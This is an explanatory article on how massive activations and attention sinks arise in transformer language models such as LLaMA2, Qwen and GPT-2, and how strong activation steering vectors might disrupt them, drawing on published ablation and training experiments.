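# How large steering vectors disturb massive activations and attention sinks in language models

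## What are massive activations, attention sinks and steering vectors?

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves without retraining it. While the model generates text, the user adds a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to its hidden states, the long lists of numbers that carry intermediate results from layer to layer. The right vector can make the output more joyful or less sycophantic, or make the model more likely to refuse a harmful request. Larger multiples of the same vector usually strengthen the effect until the output collapses, meaning it becomes repetitive or meaningless.

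In most large language models, a few numbers in those hidden states, always in the same places, are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. These numbers are called massive activations. They occur at one or a few tokens (the words and word pieces that a model processes), nearly always including the first. Most attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, put a large part of their attention on these same tokens regardless of the tokens' content, so the tokens are called attention sinks. A steering vector is added to the same hidden states, so a large one could disrupt the massive activations and attention sinks, and this could cause some of the damage from strong steering.

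### One token through one layer

The first step is a lookup: each token gets a vector of $d$ numbers from a table, with $d$ = 4,096 in LLaMA2-7B. From then on the model keeps one running vector per token, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. A layer has two blocks, attention first and then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write both updates in the same form for the Llama family, whose design strongly influenced Qwen and Mistral:

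$$h \leftarrow h + F(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)), \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Here $F$ is the attention block or the MLP, and $\lVert h \rVert$ is the norm of $h$, its length as a vector. (A learned scale for each coordinate follows, which one can fold into the next weight matrix.)

Blocks only add to the residual stream, so a huge number written by an early block stays there until a later block adds its negative. The same is true of a steering vector. RMSNorm rescales the copy of $h$ that each block receives to length $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 for LLaMA2-7B, without changing its direction. Doubling all of $h$ therefore doesn't change the block's input, but doubling one dominant coordinate shrinks every other coordinate in the copy. Models that normalize before each block are called "pre-norm". GPT-2 does this with LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean,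 and Gemma 2 and 3 normalize each block's output as well.

In the attention block, each head multiplies the normalized vector of token $i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $u_i$. It then computes

$$\ell_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\ell_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{\ell_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,u_j$$

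The score $\ell_{ij}$ is the attention logit, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of a query or key. The middle formula is the softmax, which turns logits into attention weights. The sums stop at $i$ because a token cannot draw on the tokens after it. (Llama models also rotate queries and keys according to their position before taking the product.)

The attention weights from each token sum to one, so a head must assign them somewhere even when it has nothing useful to retrieve. The softmax is also very sensitive to gaps between logits. If one token has a logit of 7 and a thousand others have a logit of 0, the first token gets $e^7/(e^7+1000)$, or about 52% of the weight. With a logit of 5 it would get 13%, and with a logit of 9 it would get 89%. A fairly modest change in a query or a key can therefore greatly reduce or increase the weight on a sink.

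The block joins the outputs $o_i$ of all heads, multiplies them by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. The MLP then handles each token separately. It multiplies the normalized vector by two matrices, passes one product through a smooth gating function, multiplies the result by the other product coordinate by coordinate and maps it back to $d$ numbers. After the last layer, one more RMSNorm and an unembedding matrix turn the token's vector into a score for every item in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

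### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. Their deliberately loose definition counts a value as a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same hidden state. The three models they describe in most detail have activations that easily meet both criteria.

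| Model | Largest value | Second largest | Median | Coordinates | Tokens that carry them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | the first; the first period or newline |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | the first |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | the first; delimiters; some words such as "and" and "of" |

The coordinates depend on the model, not on the text, so one can speak of a model's massive coordinates. The values also vary little between texts. Over 100 long texts, the largest value in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. Massive activations are rare. For a short sentence, LLaMA2-7B produces about 40,000 numbers at any one layer, and at most four of them are massive. Massive activations differ from the outlier features that researchers had described earlier, which are coordinates with values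 above about 6 across many layers and a fair share of tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues counted 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none was a massive coordinate.

In LLaMA2-7B, the massive values appear abruptly in the output of layer 2, stay nearly the same size up to layer 30 and then shrink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the MLP in layer 2 causes the jump, and that the values shrink because a late block writes values of the same size with the opposite sign. The emergence layer is the layer whose MLP first writes the massive activation, which is layer 2 of 32 in LLaMA2-7B and layer 7 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. GPT-2 small shows a similar jump, to a value near 3,000 in coordinate 447 of the first token. In Gemma 2 2B, a value of about that size builds up gradually over all the layers, perhaps because of the model's extra normalization.

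Whether a token develops massive activations depends far more on its position than on its meaning. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models and found that between 98.4% and 99.9% of tokens developed massive activations when placed at the start of a text. The same tokens rarely did so later in the text.

Newer models still have massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that Gemma 3's massive activations exceeded 65,536, the upper limit of the 16-bit number format float16, and that the overflow broke both inference and fine-tuning. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, describe them as pervasive and trace their onset to a single coordinate in the input of the MLP that writes the large values.

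Published sizes of massive activations depend on which tokens are measured. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, report maxima of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B and only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. They recorded activations at chosen words in a sentence. Llama's tokenizer puts a begin-of-text marker before the sentence, so a word is never in the first position, while Qwen2.5's tokenizer adds no marker by default. This difference probably explains much of the gap, because Llama-3-8B does develop massive activations at the first position, for 99.8% of its vocabulary.

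### Attention sinks

A sink token receives a large share of attention whatever its content, and an attention sink is the pattern in which many heads place most of their attention on such a token. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token often gets the most attention of any token in 98% of heads. They also require a sink token to carry little information, since some tokens attract attention for good reason.

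Counting sinks requires a threshold. One criterion in the survey counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives from all positions in the text exceeds the average over tokens by a large factor, such as 1,000. Each position's attention weights sum to one, so that average is exactly 1. With a factor of 1,000, a sink in a text of 4,096 tokens must receive about a quarter of all the attention, and no token can qualify in a text of fewer than 1,000 tokens. Sink counts from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless the threshold and text length match.

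Massive activations and attention sinks mostly occur on the same tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear in the output of layer 2, and Sun, Chen and colleagues found that from layer 3 onward, attention concentrates on the tokens that carry them. However, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with altered normalization that kept their sinks but had almost no massive activations. An attention logit depends on the query as well as the key, so a sink could also fail while its massive activation stays intact. Studies of steering therefore need to measure both.

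### Steering vectors

The basic operation, as Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write it, is

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and the number $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common choice for $v$ is a mean-difference vector. One runs the model on texts that show the target behaviour and on contrasting texts, records the residual stream at one layer, and subtracts the second average from the first. The contrasting texts may express the opposite behaviour or may simply be random output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used 500 generated texts on each side and averaged over all tokens in each text. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, used 256 pairs, recorded only the last token of each prompt and rescaled the difference to length 1.

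The effect of steering on attention sinks depends on whether the vector is added before or after the emergence layer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues illustrate their results with a middle layer, and Aparin and Gaintseva steered three quarters of the way through the model. At those depths, the massive activations are normally already in the residual stream when the vector is added.

Which token positions are steered matters even more. Taimeskhanov and colleagues mostly added $v$ at every position of the prompt, including the first token, so the sink itself received the vector. In some runs they steered only the last token. This leaves the first token's keys and values unchanged, because tokens can't attend to later ones, so any effect on the sink has to come through the steered token's own query and key, or through the tokens that follow it.

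### Relative strength

On its own, $\alpha$ says very little. The same $\alpha$ means one thing for a vector of length 1 and another for a raw difference of averages, which can have any length. It also has to compete with a residual stream that grows with depth. In GPT-2 XL the norm rises by about 4.5% per layer, roughly eightfold over 48 layers. In Llama 3.1 8B it grows more or less in a straight line and is of the same order as the layer number, so a unit vector with $\alpha$ = 8 is about half as long as the hidden state at layer 15 and about a quarter as long at layer 30. The more useful quantity is the relative strength,

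$$r = \frac{\lVert \alpha v \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Two random directions in a space this large are nearly at right angles. If $v$ is at right angles to $h$, then $h + v$ points $\arctan r$ away from $h$, which is 27° for $r$ = 0.5, 45° for $r$ = 1 and 72° for $r$ = 3. After RMSNorm, the original component is $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$ of the size it would have without steering, or 89%, 71% and 32% for the same values of $r$.

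Even at a single layer, $r$ differs from token to token. Aparin and Gaintseva measured hidden-state norms in seven models and found that in Llama and Qwen the first token's norm differs markedly from the rest, while in Gemma the norms vary widely at most layers. In LLaMA2-7B, published activation sizes imply a norm of very roughly 20 for an ordinary token (a median magnitude of 0.2 over 4,096 coordinates) and at least 2,600 for the first token, which is the sink. A steering vector of length 10 then has $r$ ≈ 0.5 on an ordinary token and $r$ ≈ 0.004 on the sink. These values are calculated from unsteered activations, not measured by steering the model, but they differ by a factor of more than a hundred, so even a large error would leave a wide gap. A single quoted value of $r$ describes ordinary tokens, so the value for the sink should be given separately.

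### From steering to collapse

One example of moderate and excessive strength adds a unit vector for the Eiffel Tower at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where a typical norm is about 15. The vector was found with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits hidden states into interpretable directions. With $\alpha$ = 8 ($r$ ≈ 0.5), the model answers "Who are you?" by presenting itself as a large metal structure. With $\alpha$ = 11 ($r$ ≈ 0.7), it answers the same question with repetitive gibberish, and high strengths can reduce the output to "E E E E E". The limit depends on the prompt. When asked for business ideas, the model shows no obvious effect at $\alpha$ = 8 and clearly mentions the tower at $\alpha$ = 11.

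Steering could break a model without disturbing its attention sinks. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that if one adds $v$ at every position and lets $\alpha$ grow without bound, the final scores approach those of the normalized steering vector alone, so the prompt no longer affects them. The proof uses only the additive stream and the normalization, so it would also hold in a model without sinks. However, it describes a limit, and $r$ ≈ 0.7 is far from it. By the formula above, about 80% of a token's original content remains after RMSNorm. Attention weights can change much more sharply than that when the logits shift, so disrupted sinks are a plausible cause. Few experiments have recorded attention while a steering vector was active, so much of the evidence on whether sinks break when steering breaks a model comes from experiments that damaged sinks by other means, or from the equations.

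## How do a few outsized coordinates hold attention in place?

A massive activation holds attention on the first token indirectly, through normalization. An early MLP writes the activation into that token's vector, and RMSNorm then turns the vector into almost the same input for every later attention block, whatever the text. The token therefore has a nearly fixed key, which most queries match, and a value vector so small that attending to the token changes very little. The research behind this explanation did not use steering vectors, so its implications for steering have to be derived from the mechanism's equations.

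### How an early MLP singles out the first token

The first token can attend only to itself, so every head gives it a weight of 1 regardless of queries and keys. The attention block therefore multiplies that token's normalized vector by a fixed matrix, whereas every later token receives a blend of several tokens' values. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, this fixed matrix turns nearly any first token toward one particular direction, and the MLP in the emergence layer responds strongly to that direction.

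Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* that LLaMA2's first attention layer already separates the first token from all later ones, and that a single unit in the first MLP distinguishes the two groups perfectly. A few other MLP neurons then produce the first token's large norm.

A text that repeats a single word is a good test of this account. Every token averages identical values, so its attention output is the same as the first token's. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, proved that in models without learned position embeddings, all the repeated tokens have identical hidden states, so they all carry massive activations and the sink disperses. They counted a head as having a sink if, in texts of 64 tokens, the first token received more than 30% of its attention on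 average. On natural text, 92% of heads in LLaMA2-7B and 99% in LLaMA3-8B met this criterion, and on repeated tokens none did. In GPT-2 XL, which has learned position embeddings, the share fell only from 77% to 62%.

The jump in size comes from the form of the MLP, which multiplies two projections of the same vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that for tokens with massive activations, the gating function in LLaMA2-7B passes its input through almost unchanged. The output is then quadratic in the input, and for each massive coordinate $k$ a single direction dominates:

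$$\mathrm{MLP}(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the normalized vector, $s$ is the trigger direction with length 1, $\theta$ is the angle between them, and $\lambda_k$ is the gain, which is far larger for massive coordinates than for others. The massive coordinates share nearly the same $s$, so they jump together and keep almost fixed ratios. For a random vector in 4,096 dimensions, $\cos^2\theta$ averages 1/4,096, so a token's vector has to align with $s$ much more closely than a random one to set off the jump. The formula implies that turning a perfectly aligned vector 45° away from $s$ would halve its massive activations.

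Periods and newlines reach the same direction through a different mechanism. In some early heads, a delimiter attends mostly to itself, so its attention output resembles that of a first token.

### The emergence layer in current models

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, located the emergence layer in ten models. It comes early in all of them, and its position is mostly consistent within a model family.

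| Emergence layer | Models |
|---|---|
| 2 | Mistral-7B, Phi-3-mini, DeepSeek-LLM-7B |
| 4 | Qwen2.5-7B (base and Instruct) |
| 5 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
| 6 | Llama 3.1 8B |
| 7 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B-Instruct |

Shi and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B most closely. Its massive activation first appeared at the same layer for questions, mathematics, logic and open-ended text, and for inputs from about 10 tokens to more than 1,000. The RMSNorm before the MLP helps produce this activation by multiplying each coordinate by a learned scale. In layer 7, the first token's vector is concentrated in coordinates with large scales, so it enters the MLP with a much larger norm than the other tokens' vectors. When they removed this RMSNorm, the massive activation still formed but was much smaller. When they removed the MLP instead, the first token's values still rose in the middle layers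 but then faded.

Published reports disagree about which layer forms the massive activation in Llama 3.1 8B. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, switched off one layer's MLP at a time and found that the peak in the first token's norm disappeared only when they switched off the first or the second. Gu and colleagues likewise saw a very large first-token norm from about layer 2 in LLaMA3-8B. Shi and colleagues also report that in Llama 3.1 the first token's norm keeps growing after the layer they identify, so the rise may be spread over several layers, and different criteria may pick out different ones. A vector added at layer 4 arrives after the massive activation has formed on one account and before it on the other, so anyone steering that early should first plot the first token's norm.

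### Almost the same vector on every input

After the emergence layer, the residual stream carries the massive activation forward. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the middle blocks typically write values 100 to 1,000 times smaller into the massive coordinates, which are too small to change them much.

Later tokens can't change the first token's vector either, because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. So in a Llama model whose input always starts with the same begin-of-text marker, the first token's vector at each layer is identical for every prompt. Qwen3-4B has no such marker, so its first token varies. But Shi and colleagues found that from the emergence layer on, its first-token vectors pointed in nearly the same direction for different inputs, and that their norm barely changed through the middle layers.

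RMSNorm removes most of the remaining differences. In LLaMA2-7B, the two massive activations of 2,622 and 1,547 give the first token a norm of about 3,040. Rescaling the vector to length 64 turns them into about 55 and 33, while a typical coordinate of 0.2 becomes 0.004. On an ordinary token with a norm of about 20, the same 0.2 would become 0.64. The first token's other coordinates are therefore about 150 times smaller than an ordinary token's when they reach an attention block, which receives essentially two numbers in a fixed ratio. These figures are calculated from published activation sizes, but direct measurements agree with them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the vectors of tokens with massive activations varied before the emergence layer and had cosine similarities close to 1 after it.

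Once two coordinates dominate the vector, making them larger hardly changes the normalized result. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models and found that turning off weight decay, which normally keeps parameters small, raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275, while the share of heads with sinks fell from 46% to 34%. A larger massive activation should still make the sink harder to disturb, because any added vector then has a smaller relative strength $r$ on that token.

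### A fixed key that most queries match

A head computes the sink token's key by multiplying its normalized vector by the key matrix. With only two or three coordinates that matter, the key is a mix of two or three fixed vectors, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in practice sink keys usually occupy one or two of a head's dimensions. (Heads in these models typically have 128.)

It would be natural to assume that a token with an enormous hidden state also has an enormous key, but RMSNorm discards the length. Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B the first token's keys are much shorter than those of other tokens. They split each query-key product into its two parts:

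$$q_i \cdot k_1 = \lVert q_i\rVert\,\lVert k_1\rVert \cos(q_i, k_1)$$

For the first token, the product of the query and key lengths was comparatively small, but the cosine of the angle between them was unusually large. The sink's high attention score therefore comes from the angle between the two vectors. A short key that points the same way as the query scores higher than a long key at right angles to it, which scores zero.

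*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that process audio and video as well as text. Their sink keys had norms near zero but were closely aligned with the queries. Zeroing the largest coordinate of those keys greatly reduced attention to the sink tokens, which shows that the match depends heavily on a single coordinate.

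Not every head has a sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues plotted the queries and keys of a typical head with a sink and a typical head without one. In the head with a sink, ordinary queries lay closer to the sink's key than to other keys, while in the other head they were about equally far from both. The plots used t-SNE, which can distort distances because it flattens many dimensions into two, so the cosines from Gu and colleagues are firmer evidence. Training experiments are also consistent with this explanation. Models with 8 dimensions per head formed sinks in 4% of heads, compared with 46% for models with 128, probably because a small head has little room to keep the sink's key apart from the others.

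*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in LLaMA2 the first token's norm and the attention it receives jump at the same layer, though this timing doesn't establish cause. Guo and colleagues found that many heads in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B already sink on the begin-of-text marker. At that layer, the key can only come from the marker's own embedding. Massive activations are therefore one way to produce a distinctive, constant key, and the usual way in the middle layers.

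Thousands of different queries can all score highly against one constant key only if they have a component in common. In some models, this component comes from a learned bias added to every query. Llama models have no query bias, so the common component must come from the hidden states of ordinary tokens.

Those hidden states do share a direction. In *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, Tuomi (2026) averaged the residual stream of the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2 over many texts, leaving out the first 16 positions to avoid the sink. From layer 2 to layer 28, the norm of this average stayed between 33% and 44% of a typical token's norm, and its direction hardly depended on which half of the texts Tuomi used. The activity of MLP units depends on this direction. Removing it at layer 10 raised the share of strongly active units about ninefold,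 far more than removing an equally large amount of a random direction did. Tuomi didn't test attention queries, but the query matrix must turn a constant part of the hidden state into a constant part of the query, so this direction is a plausible source of the match with the sink.

### A value close to zero

The sink's value vector is computed from the same nearly constant input as its key, so training can make that vector close to zero for all texts. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors in LLaMA3-8B are much shorter than those of other tokens. Guo and colleagues found that delimiters also have small value vectors, but not as small as those of the begin-of-text marker.

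A head that puts most of its attention on a sink token outputs almost nothing. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) give a clear example from the first layer of Gemma 7B in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* One head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the begin-of-text marker. In their test sentence, the marker had the smallest value norm of any token and the apostrophe had the largest. The head therefore outputs a lot after an apostrophe and very little otherwise.

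The sink's value vector isn't exactly zero, so the sink also adds a small, nearly constant vector to the output of every token that attends to it. But losing the sink would have a larger effect through the other tokens. Suppose a head gives the sink 90% of its attention and the remaining tokens share 10%. If the sink's share falls to 50%, the total weight on the other tokens rises fivefold, and so does their contribution to the head's output if their relative weights stay the same. A head that had added almost nothing would start adding a noticeable weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors.

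### How the last layers remove it

The MLPs that cancel the massive activation are at the end of the model, in layer 31 of 32 in LLaMA2-7B and in the last two layers of Qwen3 8B. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the same exceptionally high gains in these MLPs as in the emergence layer, so the cancellation seems to use the same quadratic mechanism.

One reason for the removal, which follows from the equations, is that the first token must also predict the token after it. With the massive activation still in place, the final RMSNorm would reduce almost every first token to the same vector and give them all the same prediction. In Qwen models, however, Shi and colleagues observed massive activations appearing again on the first token in the last two layers. They don't explain this, but these activations may be the cancelling values themselves. A failed cancellation should do limited harm to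 generated text, because later tokens have only a layer or two left in which to attend to the first one.

### A full trace in GPT-2

GPT-2 small has only 124 million parameters, and it is the model in which researchers have followed the chain most completely. It differs from Llama in two useful ways: it adds a learned embedding for each position to the token's embedding, and it adds a learned bias $b_Q$ to every query. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, expanded the attention score to see what these do. With $x_i$ and $x_j$ as the inputs for the attending token and its target, the score before scaling is

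$$q_i \cdot k_j = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) + b_Q\cdot(W_K x_j) + \text{terms without } j$$

The terms without $j$ are the same for every target, so they cancel in the softmax. The middle term depends only on the target. If it is large for one token, every other token will tend to attend to that token, regardless of what either token means.

The dot product of the query bias and the key is large for the first token because the first MLP turns the embedding of position 1 into a vector with extreme values in coordinates 138, 378 and 447, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. In most layers, the product of the query bias and the key matrix also has its largest entries in these coordinates. The key at position 1 therefore points the same way as the query bias, while the keys at all other positions point away from it.

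Ran-Milo and colleagues then changed one part of the model at a time. They used 300 texts of prose, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens, and measured the attention from tokens in the second half of each text to the first token, averaged over all heads in layers 4 to 11.

| Change to GPT-2 small | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Give the first token the embedding of position 2 | 1.7% |
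| Swap the MLP-processed signals of positions 1 and 2 | 3.5% |
| Swap the raw position embeddings at the same point | 55.7% |
| Remove all position embeddings | 9.9% |
| Zero the first token's own embedding | 56.1% |
| Skip all MLPs | 28.3% |
| Set all query biases to zero | 25.1% |
| Zero the key weights for coordinates 138, 378 and 447 | 36.7% |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 56.3% |

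The attention sink depends almost entirely on the first token's position, not on which token it is. Position matters only after the MLP has processed the token, since swapping the raw embeddings has almost no effect.

More surprisingly, the sink keeps 45% of its attention without the query bias, and 65% when the keys are computed without the three massive coordinates. The first result means that ordinary queries must match the sink's key in other ways too. The second intervention measures only the massive coordinates' direct contribution to the key, because their values remain in the residual stream, where they still dominate the normalization and shrink everything else in the first token's vector.

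The details of the circuit don't carry over to other models. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that sinks also form in models without query biases, without position embeddings and even without MLPs. GPT-2 shares the general scheme with Llama and Qwen, in which an early MLP gives the first token a few extreme coordinates and later queries match the key those coordinates produce.

### Why models learn to do this

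The usual explanation for attention sinks is that attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing to contribute puts its weight on a token with a tiny value vector, which has little effect on the head's output. Training experiments support this. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with sigmoid attention, in which the weights don't have to sum to one, and found no sinks in models of up to 1 billion parameters. Sun, Canziani and colleagues gave each head a gate that could reduce its output depending on the current token. The share of heads with sinks fell from 46% to 6%, and the model predicted text equally well.

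Barbero and colleagues explain why idle heads would be worth having. Each attention layer blends information from different tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors can become too similar to tell apart. Barbero and colleagues call this over-mixing, and they bound how strongly a change in token $i$ at the input can affect token $j$ after $L$ layers:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j}\; \prod_{l=1}^{L} \bar a^{(l)}$$

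$C$ limits how much any layer can magnify a difference. A path is a route information can take from token $i$ to token $j$ in $L$ steps, and $\bar a^{(l)}$ is the attention weight at step $l$, summed over heads, plus a term for staying at the same token. If most attention goes to the first token, the weights between ordinary tokens are small, and so are the products along these paths.

To test the idea, researchers changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the other tokens' vectors changed. They changed much more without the begin-of-text marker, and attention was also spread more evenly. The comparison is imperfect because a model that normally receives the marker may malfunction in other ways without it.

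Barbero and colleagues' account also predicts more sinks in deeper models and in models trained on longer contexts. The Llama 3.1 family fits the first prediction. The share of heads that put at least 80% of their attention on the first token is 46% in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. The small models that Barbero and colleagues trained fit the second, since those trained on 128-token contexts had almost no sinks and those trained on longer contexts had many.

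Sun, Canziani and colleagues draw a nearly opposite conclusion about length, that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough. When they trained a model only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context, the share of heads with sinks dropped from 46% to 13% with no loss in prediction quality. But they counted sinks in 64-token texts, and they hadn't trained this model to make predictions that early in a text, so the drop may partly reflect unfamiliar conditions. There is much stronger evidence that sinks let heads stay idle than for any explanation of why this helps.

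### Where a steering vector could interfere

The mechanism has two weak points. One is that the massive activation must form on the sink token and persist there. Before the emergence layer, the first token's vector is of ordinary size, so an added vector could turn it away from the trigger direction $s$ and weaken or prevent the massive activation. After that layer, the first token's vector is much harder to turn. In LLaMA2-7B, turning it by 45° would take a perpendicular vector with a length of about 3,000, which is roughly 150 times the norm of an ordinary token and far larger than anyone would use on purpose.

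The sink is also vulnerable because queries from ordinary tokens must keep the component that matches its key. These tokens have no massive activations to protect them, and strong steering often reaches $r$ = 0.5 or more. In GPT-2, part of the match comes from the query bias, which the model adds after normalization, so changes to the hidden state cannot shrink that part. In Llama, the whole match comes from the normalized hidden state. If the steering vector is at right angles to that state and adds nothing to the query's match with any key, RMSNorm shrinks every logit of the steered token by the factor $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$. For a sink with a logit of 7 among a thousand tokens at 0, the sink's share of attention would fall from 52% to about 34% at $r$ = 0.5 and 12% at $r$ = 1.

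Real steering vectors also add a term to the query. Because the sink's key is nearly constant, this term shifts the sink's logit by about the same amount for every steered token of similar norm. Depending on its sign, the shift could weaken the sink further or strengthen it.

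## What fails when massive activations or sinks are removed?

Researchers have damaged massive activations and attention sinks without a steering vector by overwriting a few activations, deleting the first token's keys and values, or filtering the residual stream. Experiments in 2023 and 2024, mostly on Llama 2, suggested that the two always occur together and that models cannot work without them. Researchers later found models that run almost normally without their massive activations, and trained others that have sinks but hardly any massive activations.

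Most of these experiments measure perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss in predicting the next token. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Guessing uniformly over Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 32,000.

### Zeroing the massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues ran LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B normally up to the layer where massive activations first appear, set those few values to zero and let the models continue. Perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose from 4.88 to 5,729 in the 13B model and overflowed to infinity in the 7B model. Average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 40%, fell from 69% to 37% in the 7B model and from 72% to 37.5% in the 13B model.

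As a control, Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed an equal number of activations of roughly median size, which did no harm. This control is weak because a median value in LLaMA2-7B is only 0.2, so zeroing it changes almost nothing. In a more informative test, they replaced each massive activation with its average over 100 texts. The 7B model's perplexity stayed at 5.47 and its accuracy changed by 0.01 percentage points. The model depends on these values being present, but not on how they vary from text to text. The researchers therefore describe massive activations as biases, constants that the model adds regardless of the input.

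It follows from the equations that zeroing the two massive values, which normally dominate RMSNorm, makes the first token lose both its fixed key and its near-zero value vector. Later tokens may then stop attending to it, or they may keep attending to it and take in content they normally wouldn't receive. The perplexity figures can't distinguish between these two kinds of harm.

### Dropping the first tokens from the cache

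A model that generates text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache. To save memory, one can keep only the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that this works until the first token leaves the cache, when the model's performance collapses. Dropping the first token removes the sink itself, since later tokens can no longer attend to it.

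They tested Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens, always with room for 1,024 tokens in the cache.

| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| The first 4 and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 newlines in place of the first 4, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

The newline control shows that the model doesn't need the content of the opening words. The model also performed well when Xiao and colleagues recomputed all keys and values from the latest tokens at every step. Recomputing also drops the original first tokens, but it puts a new token in first place, and almost any token in first place becomes a sink.

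Deleting the sink does so much damage because its share of the attention goes to the remaining tokens. A head that had put 90% of its attention on the sink would put ten times as much on each of the other tokens.

The damage already varied widely between models in 2023. On a longer test of 400,000 tokens, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 3,360 without its first tokens, 11.88 with one of them restored and 9.59 with four. Restoring one token lowered MPT-7B's perplexity from 460 to 15. Falcon-7B and Pythia-12B were affected much less, with perplexities of 17.9 and 21.6 without the first tokens and about 12 with one restored.

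The harm from removing sinks depends on how the model was trained. Xiao and colleagues trained small models of 160 million parameters, some with a special learned token at the start of every text. Removing the first tokens raised the ordinary model's perplexity from 18 to 28. Keeping the special token was enough to hold the other model's perplexity at 18, but removing it raised perplexity to 1,235. That model was apparently more fragile because it relied on a single dedicated sink.

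Leaving the begin-of-text marker out of a prompt is a much milder change than deleting the sink. According to *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026), when the marker is missing, Llama models form a new sink in their earliest layers on whatever token comes first.

### Filtering out the signal that feeds the sink

Some directions in the residual stream have little direct effect on the model's vocabulary scores, because the unembedding matrix maps them to nearly zero. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) ranks all directions by how strongly this matrix scales them and calls the weakest 5% the "dark" subspace. In LLaMA2-13B, the MLP in the emergence layer writes a very long vector into the first token, and that vector lies almost entirely in the dark subspace.

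Cancedda then removed dark directions from the residual stream after a chosen layer and measured the prediction error on 405 English prompts. For layers up to about the 20th or 25th, this did more harm than removing the same number of random directions. Two further tests traced the harm to the first token:

- Cancedda swapped the dark components of each token with those of the token at the same position in another text. This disturbs every token except the first, whose vector is the same for all prompts. The dark subspace no longer stood out as especially important.
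- When Cancedda filtered only the first token, the special importance of the dark subspace returned.

Removing many more directions did little damage when the dark subspace was left intact. Cancedda removed a quarter of all directions after layer 12 this way, and the average error rose only from 2.47 to 2.74, equivalent to a rise in perplexity from about 12 to 15.5.

Filtering out dark directions right after the emergence layer also often made the generated text repetitive, for example a long string of single letters and short fragments. When the filter spared the sink, the model wrote coherent sentences. Cancedda suggests that heads mostly copy information from earlier tokens, so heads that can't attend to the sink copy too much.

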